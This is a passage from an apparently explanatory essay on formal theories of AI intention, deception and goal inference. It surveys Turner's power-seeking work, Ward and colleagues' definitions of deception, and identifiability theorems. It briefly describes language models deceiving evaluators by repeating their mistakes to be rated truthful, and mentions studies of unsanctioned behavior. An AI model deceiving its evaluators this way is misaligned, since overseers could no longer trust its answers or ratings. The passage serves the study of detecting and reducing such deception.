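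Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and a later chapter extends the theory to learned policies. That extension is the right step, but even a theorem about most learned policies would not establish whether a particular company's model is an exception.

### Definitions of intention and deception

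Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have tried to define intention and deception precisely enough to test for them in AI systems. Their definition of intention, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), depends on what an agent would do if the result were guaranteed anyway. Suppose a waiter tells a guest that the coffee has run out, and she orders tea. If he would not have told her had she been certain to order tea anyway, he told her in order to make her order tea.

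*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) had already defined deception. Under its definition, a waiter deceives a guest if he intentionally causes her to believe that the coffee has run out when it has not, and he does not believe it himself. The paper also defines belief by behavior. The guest believes that the coffee has run out if she acts as she would after seeing the pot empty, and would act differently if she saw that it was full.

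One consequence is that the waiter can intend to influence the guest's decision only if that decision affects something he cares about. This can be checked, but most people would have accepted it without a proof. It is useful because it suggests a remedy, which is to train a system so that it gets no credit for what it gains by influencing the listener. Ward and colleagues report that their approach reduced deception in simulated agents and in language models. In the language-model experiments, the goal that could lead to deception was getting an evaluator to rate the answers as truthful, which a model can sometimes do by repeating the evaluator's mistakes.

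The 2024 paper also shows how to infer the intentions of language models from their behavior. This demonstrates that researchers can apply the definition, but not that it leads to correct predictions about models in use. Still, the definition suggests a good test, and Järviniemi and colleagues ran something like it when they varied whether unsanctioned behavior would achieve anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies under the definitions. A second waiter might want the guest to have coffee, always act against his own wishes, and tell the same lie on exactly the same occasions. An observer who assumes that people act to get what they want will conclude that both waiters intend to make her order tea, and will predict the lies correctly in both cases.

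### Two halves of one subject

Richens and colleagues place their theorem beside two older problems. In each, the observer knows two of three things and works out the remaining one:

| Known | To be found | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and goal | Policy | Enough computing power to plan |
| Environment and policy | Goal | A model of the agent's rationality, and often a second environment |
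| Policy and goal | Environment | An agent that is competent at many goals |

On this view, a negative result usually describes a case where the observer has too little data, or assumes too little, for a positive result to hold. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition shows this explicitly because it is both sufficient and necessary for identification.

The same is true of beliefs. Richens and Everitt recover a causal model from an agent's decisions under many changes to its environment, while Bellot and colleagues show how little an observer can conclude from behavior in one environment. Bellot and colleagues rely partly on the earlier result, citing it as a reason to think that capable AI systems can be described as having world models. They also prove that behavior alone can't show whether a system believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

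Positive theorems can also be used to predict failures. If good decisions after every change would reveal what causes what, then no training method can guarantee such decisions from data that lack that information. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that learns to predict a label, such as a diagnosis, from other features. If its data fit equally well whether the disease causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease, the program cannot be guaranteed to work well after somebody changes one of them. This is as much a prediction of failure as anything in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and the developer can learn from it more exactly which data are missing.

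The negative results have so far been the most useful part of the formal work for people who want to infer goals, but they are not the main predictive work that formal definitions have done. The bare claim that behavior fits many goals only restates what Quine, Davidson and the economists knew. Other results go further and show how many goals fit, which of the differences between them matter, and what further observation would resolve those differences. The older arguments could not have helped a waiter decide whether to watch for another year or move the coffee to the far end of the room.

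Neither the positive nor the negative theorems have yet predicted much about the goals of large language models. Researchers have mostly tested the positive theorems in small simulated worlds, and the negative ones mostly limit what developers can conclude. The clearest exception is Sutter and colleagues' prediction about flexible maps, which they confirmed on real language models, but it concerned a method for studying models rather than the models' goals.
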